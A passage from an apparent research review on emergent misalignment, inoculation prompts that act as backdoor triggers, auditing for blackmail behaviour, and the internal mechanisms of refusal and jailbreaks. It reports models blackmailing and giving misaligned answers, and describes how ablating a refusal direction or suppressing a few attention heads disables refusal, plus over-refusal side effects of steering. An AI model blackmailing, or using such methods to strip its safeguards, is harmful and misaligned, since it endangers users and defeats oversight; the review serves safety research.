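Training on the data in the second row achieved little, even though a judge model had filtered out every response that took the bad action. To get the better responses in the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. For the advice, they had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, a document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave. Most of the benefit disappeared without this rewriting.

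Training on 3 million tokens of advice data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. Training on the dilemmas lowered the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate, broader audit, whereas the model trained on advice did better on both.

Corrective data can consist of documents rather than example responses. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents of this kind can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents describing different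 intended values.

Documents about well-behaved AI may not need to be present throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues added them only at the very end, using about a tenth as much artificial text. After fine-tuning, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout.

Corrective training can leave misaligned behavior that is hard to detect. After Dubiński and colleagues trained the insecure-code GPT-4o model on 10,000 ordinary conversations, it still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with a coding cue, about ten times the rate without one. The overall rate was low, but two of the eight questions accounted for much of it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating.

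### Choosing a different teacher

Switching to another teacher model removed blackmail and date confusion from Gemini, but a new teacher may have unwanted traits of its own or write worse responses.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harmful training does less damage when a model learns from its own responses. They used a system prompt to get GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They then trained each model on 6,000 of its own answers or 6,000 of the other model's, with the same prompt in place. When tested with that prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. In another version of the experiment, learning from its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

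A likely reason for the benefit is that a model assigns higher probability to its own responses, so training on them changes it less. In further tests, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable for the model. This also suggests that whether a teacher is safe depends on the student model.

### Inoculation prompts

A developer may want to keep a dataset despite its unwanted side effects. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already calls for the behavior in the examples, training puts less pressure on the model to change its default behavior. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the method in training its production models.

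*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt very rarely showed broad misalignment when tested without a system prompt. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The inoculation prompt in effect acts as a backdoor trigger.

Other prompts can also trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless-looking facts that match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was restored.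 Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behavior.

The effect of an inoculation prompt depends heavily on its wording. When a different prompt asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the behavior disappeared in every run and returned only under very similar prompts. We can't yet predict which wording will produce a narrow trigger.

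Several studies from 2026 look for ways to contain the trigger:

- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches the model a new token that marks quarantined behavior. All the cues tested still raised misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did so too.
- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the prompt to only part of the data. In its harmful-advice experiments, unrelated prompts with the same structure as the inoculation prompt caused the most leakage.
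- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) starts from an inoculated model and restores the prompt, then trains the model to respond as it would without it.

Training against a known trigger is straightforward, but developers also have to worry about prompts nobody thought to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Developers could use that similarity to decide which prompts to test first.

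### Auditing the trained model

Nobody can be sure how many bad examples a filter missed or what the model will learn from the remaining data, so the developer also has to test the finished model. Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and Anthropic found the blackmail problem through that assessment. Inspecting individual examples would not have revealed a gap in the safety data.

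An audit loses its value if developers train on situations too much like those it tests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on that test was near zero. But it still misbehaved much more often in situations unlike that training than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had revised its safety training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore judge a change to the training data by testing the model on situations that differ from those in the data.

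Audits also need prompts that resemble the suspicious parts of the training data, such as prompts that use the same coding formats or the phrasing of an inoculation prompt. If the bad examples all concern fish, the auditor should ask about fishing. A filter can help auditors choose what to test by flagging suspicious examples, even when deleting those examples would not prevent the unsafe behavior. The audit could still miss a trigger that appears only in examples the filter didn't flag. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

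## Inside the model, does harmful behavior run through a few features?

If harmful behavior always passed through the same few internal features, developers could watch or adjust those features even without knowing which triggers an audit had missed. Several studies have found features that control refusal or misalignment, but it is harder to show that these features normally cause the behavior.

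### One direction for refusal

In 2024, refusal seemed to have a very simple internal cause. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between its average internal activity on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones. This difference is a direction in the model's activity. They computed it at every layer and at each template token after the request, and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

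To remove the direction, they subtracted its component from the activity at every layer and token. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the activity, then

x′ = x − (r · x) r

For example, if x = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then r · x = 2, and subtracting 2r from x gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. With this component removed, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

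The removal test and the addition test agree, which is stronger evidence than either alone. But in at least one model, Llama-2 7B, the system prompt still prevented many harmful answers without the refusal direction. After Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction, the model gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests without its standard system prompt, but to only 23% with it.

### Many directions that do the same job

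*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal. Each family is a cone, which contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative weights. All the models tested had such cones with up to five dimensions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some pairs were nearly unrelated. Yet adding any one of the directions to Gemma-2-9B made it refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal, such as whether it cited safety or said that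 it lacked a body.

Removing the directions gave a different picture. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that a model no longer refused:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

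The 2024 result still partly holds, because the bottom row shows that researchers can remove most refusals with one direction if they compute it from varied examples. But the other rows show that a direction can be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that the different kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, and that each kind also had features for its own style or subject. The 11 directions may therefore be different mixtures of overlapping sets of features.

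### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Zhao and others (not the security survey discussed earlier) that found a harmfulness direction at the request's tokens and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens that follow the request. A jailbreak could suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remained.

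Different attacks affect the two signals differently. *HARC* (2026) compared three jailbreak methods while the model was reading the prompt:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | Remains | Suppressed |
| PAIR, automatically rewritten prompts | Reversed | Active |
| CodeAttack, requests in the form of code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again once the model was writing its answer, but it was already complying by then. PAIR's success is hard to reconcile with a single refusal switch, because the refusal signal was active when the model read the prompt.

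### Six changes that restore refusal

An average over many jailbreaks can hide such differences. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, by Kumar and Ahuja, therefore explains one jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for the fewest internal changes that make the model refuse the jailbreak version too:

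1. Match the tokens of the two prompts. The jailbreak is usually longer, so LOCA repeats the internal activity of some of the original request's tokens to make the lengths equal.
2. Measure how much the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer differ between the two prompts.
3. For every token and every SAE feature, estimate how much this difference would shrink if the feature had the value it has in the refused prompt.
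4. Make the single most useful change, recalculate all the estimates, and repeat.

The estimate in the third step is a product:

estimated change = (slope of the difference along the feature) × (value in refused prompt − value in jailbreak)

Suppose a feature for harmful requests has a value of 3 at one token of the refused prompt and 1 at the matching token of the jailbreak. If each unit added to the feature lowers the difference by 0.4, copying the 3 into the jailbreak should lower it by 0.8. If changing another feature should lower it by only 0.5, LOCA would change the harmful-request feature first. It would then recalculate, because the first change may have made the second unnecessary.

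In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes on average were enough to restore refusal. In Gemma-3-27B it took about nine, and this worked only from the middle layers onward. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, usually failed even after 20 changes. Those methods average a feature's effect over all tokens, so they can miss the right token. They also choose all the features at once, which can lead to changes that duplicate one another.

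The six changes vary by prompt, and even by layer. For one jailbreak that told Llama it was in "Developer Mode", two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature for harmless coding questions. In an early layer, restoring refusal for the same jailbreak took five changes. The last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which makes little sense as an explanation of why the model refused.

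The six changes were also chosen from a very large set. The Llama autoencoder has more than 125,000 features, so a 100-token prompt offers over 12 million possible changes. Finding six that restore refusal doesn't show that the jailbreak worked by altering those six, since other sets might restore it just as well. The main test also counted a refusal as restored when the first token matched, and the researchers found cases where this was misleading.

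### Neurons and attention heads

The claim that only 1% to 2% of neurons matter for safety comes from the survey by Zhao and colleagues. They trained a classifier at each layer to predict from the neurons' activity whether a prompt was harmful, then called a neuron safety-critical if its classifier weight was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average. That cutoff selects about 1.2% of any set of numbers that follows a bell curve, so the percentage mostly reflects the cutoff.

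These neurons also don't seem to form one compact mechanism. Switching them all off in Llama-2-7B gave the 47% rate of harmful answers reported earlier. Switching off only those in layers 2 to 8 gave 10.8%, compared with 8.0% for layers 12 to 18 and 0.4% for layers 22 to 28. These add up to less than half of the full effect, which may be partly because the three groups leave out about a third of the layers, and partly because neurons in different layers can compensate for each other.

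Evidence for a small set of components is stronger for attention heads, which move information between tokens. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each of 416 heads in Llama-3-8B contributed to the refusal direction across harmless requests, refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. Jailbreaks suppressed 21 heads, mostly in early layers, and made another 17 more active, mostly in middle layers.

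Yin and colleagues then directly suppressed attention heads while the model processed harmful requests it would normally refuse. Suppressing eight of the vulnerable heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95% in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Llama-2-7B. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4% and 10%. So a few heads can be enough to disable refusal, although they don't claim that real jailbreaks always work this way.

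The signals that survive an attack come from more than the heads that stay active. Suppressing those heads reduced overall activity in the middle layers by only 14% to 18%, so other components must also carry signals there.

### From one token to a group of features

Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, asked whether a single prompt token could be used to find features that control harmful behavior. They tested a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on 265 prompts from 14 categories of harm. For each prompt, they found the token whose internal activity was closest to a harmful concept, then identified that token's most active SAE features and others that were active along with them. They strengthened up to three of these features at a time and had a judge model rate the harmfulness of Gemma's answer from 1 to 5.

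This raised harm scores about as much as starting from all the tokens related to harm. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 25 of the model's 26. Strengthening most features had much less effect when the researchers rewrote the prompt to be harmless, so those features were specific to a prompt.

The result provides little evidence about how many tokens cause a jailbreak, because the rest of the prompt was still present and the researchers used the token to find the features rather than to produce the harm. A single token can be a good clue to what a whole prompt is about. The researchers also counted any rise in the harm score as a success, so the number of vulnerable layers does not measure how dangerous the answers became.

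### Personas behind emergent misalignment

The evidence for shared features is broader in emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million SAE features. They took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data, strengthened each one in the original model, and narrowed them to the ten that controlled misalignment best.

The most effective feature, named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

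The ten features are a small number of causes, but they had different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for satire could produce factual errors. No misaligned model behaved exactly as you would predict from any single feature.

Other researchers found that very small changes to the weights can produce the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and others reduced the training to a rank-1 adapter on a single table of weights. Such an adapter changes the table's output for an input x by

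change = b (a · x)

where a and b are lists of numbers learned in training. It measures one direction in the input and writes one direction in the output. It has only an eighth as many numbers to learn as the rank-8 version of LoRA described earlier. This shows that a compact change is enough, but an adapter of this form can't learn anything else, so ordinary fine-tuning may spread the change more widely.

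Soligo and others, including Turner, then found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models, and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared components. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads in each by how much they contributed to the model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

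They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads matter, but 11% to 23% of the answers were still misaligned, so other parts of the model must contribute. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

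### A small set of weights for harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights that help a model write harmful answers. They scored each weight by multiplying its value by the slope of the loss on a harmful answer. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer less likely. They zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those also important for harmless tasks.

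Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers to several kinds of jailbreak. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. Removing random weights did not have this effect. In a model with 8 billion weights, though, this share is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, spread over many layers.

Orgad and colleagues describe these weights as necessary but not sufficient, because a model with only those weights would produce nothing useful. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the knowledge behind them must have remained.

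A separate experiment removed a different set of weights before training models on narrow bad advice. The models still learned the bad advice but became less misaligned in general, and removing a set chosen for one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Removing the weights for harmful answers didn't prevent this general misalignment, which is called emergent misalignment. So the mechanism for answering harmful requests is shared across kinds of harm, but emergent misalignment seems to depend on something else.

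### How many inputs can act through few features

Harmful behavior can run through a single feature inside the model and still depend on many inputs. Suppose a role-play prompt has 100 tokens, each of which adds 0.02 to a feature for fiction, and the model complies whenever the feature exceeds 1. The total is 2. The tokens are redundant, since deleting one leaves 1.98 and deleting 40 leaves 1.2, and the model complies in both cases. Switching off the feature stops the behavior.

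The same may be true of training examples. The pieces of bad advice may all strengthen one persona, as suggested earlier. That would explain why Wang and colleagues could suppress misalignment through single features even though no small set of examples caused it.

Several findings fit this account. Every bad dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, whether about health, cars or code, made the toxic persona more active. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activity on unrelated test prompts in much the same way as on the training prompts. In their study of attention heads, Yin and colleagues found that the vulnerable heads were suppressed mostly by the text that a jailbreak added around the harmful request, while the request itself contributed little. However, they added up the effects of all the added tokens, so their result doesn't show how many of those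 tokens mattered.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes a similar narrowing across layers. Early layers gather information about harm from across the prompt, and a sparse set of neurons in the final layer then controls whether the model answers or refuses.

### Controlling a behavior is not the same as causing it

If strengthening a feature makes a model misbehave, the feature can control the behavior, but the model may normally misbehave for another reason. In the refusal experiments, for example, 11 different directions could each make Gemma refuse almost everything, but removing any one of them left at least 86% of its refusals in place.

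Weakening a feature is a better test, but it can also mislead. Wang and colleagues used the strongest adjustment that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%, which may push a feature well below its level in the original model. The model might then behave well because the feature was weakened too far, not because the effect of training was reversed. Haseeb and Tahir avoided this problem by restoring features to their levels in the original model, and some misalignment remained.

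Large changes to a model's activity can also restore refusal simply by disrupting the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied jailbreaks that supply the opening of a harmful answer. Replacing all of the model's activity at the chosen point restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did replacing it with activity from a harmless prompt. A change along the harmfulness direction restored refusal more often than a random change of the same size, by 34 percentage points in one model and 17 in the other. The direction therefore has a real effect, but a much smaller one than the 100% figure suggests.

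Backup pathways like those described earlier cause the opposite error. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and others on "hydra" features for refusal, which stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier features. A test that removes only the active features would miss them. To show that a feature normally causes a behavior, researchers would have to restore only that feature to its usual value, compare the result with random changes of the same size, and check whether other features take over.

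### Watching or adjusting features as a defense

A feature that reveals harmful behavior can be used for monitoring even if it doesn't cause the behavior. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads signals of harm from a model's internal activity, with no extra training. With Llama-3-8B, its F1 score averaged 0.888 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a specially trained safety classifier. But the average was only 0.752 with Llama-2-7B, and with Gemma-27B the detector scored 0.437 on one benchmark where WildGuard scored 0.707. Outside users of a commercial model can't run the detector because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.

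Features may also give early warning during training. The toxic persona feature was more active than usual in a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But they had found the feature after a short period of fine-tuning, by studying misalignment they already knew about. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A developer who didn't know what to look for would have to work out which of the 100 mattered.

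Adjusting features tends to have more side effects. Joad and colleagues tested steering on prompts that the original models handled correctly half the time. With strong steering toward refusal, Gemma refused nearly all the harmful prompts but also nearly all the harmless ones, so it was still right about half the time. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tried adding the harmfulness direction at four layers and three strengths during an attack, and no setting restored refusal selectively.

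Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights also made models follow instructions less well and refuse more harmless questions about money. They present the method as a way to study models, not as a finished defense. Anyone who can download and retrain such a model could undo most of the protection.

*HARC* proposes linking the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that a model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful. This should help most against attacks like DAN, which leave the harmfulness signal in place. CodeAttack suppresses both the harmfulness and refusal signals while the model reads the prompt, so the defense would have much less signal to use.
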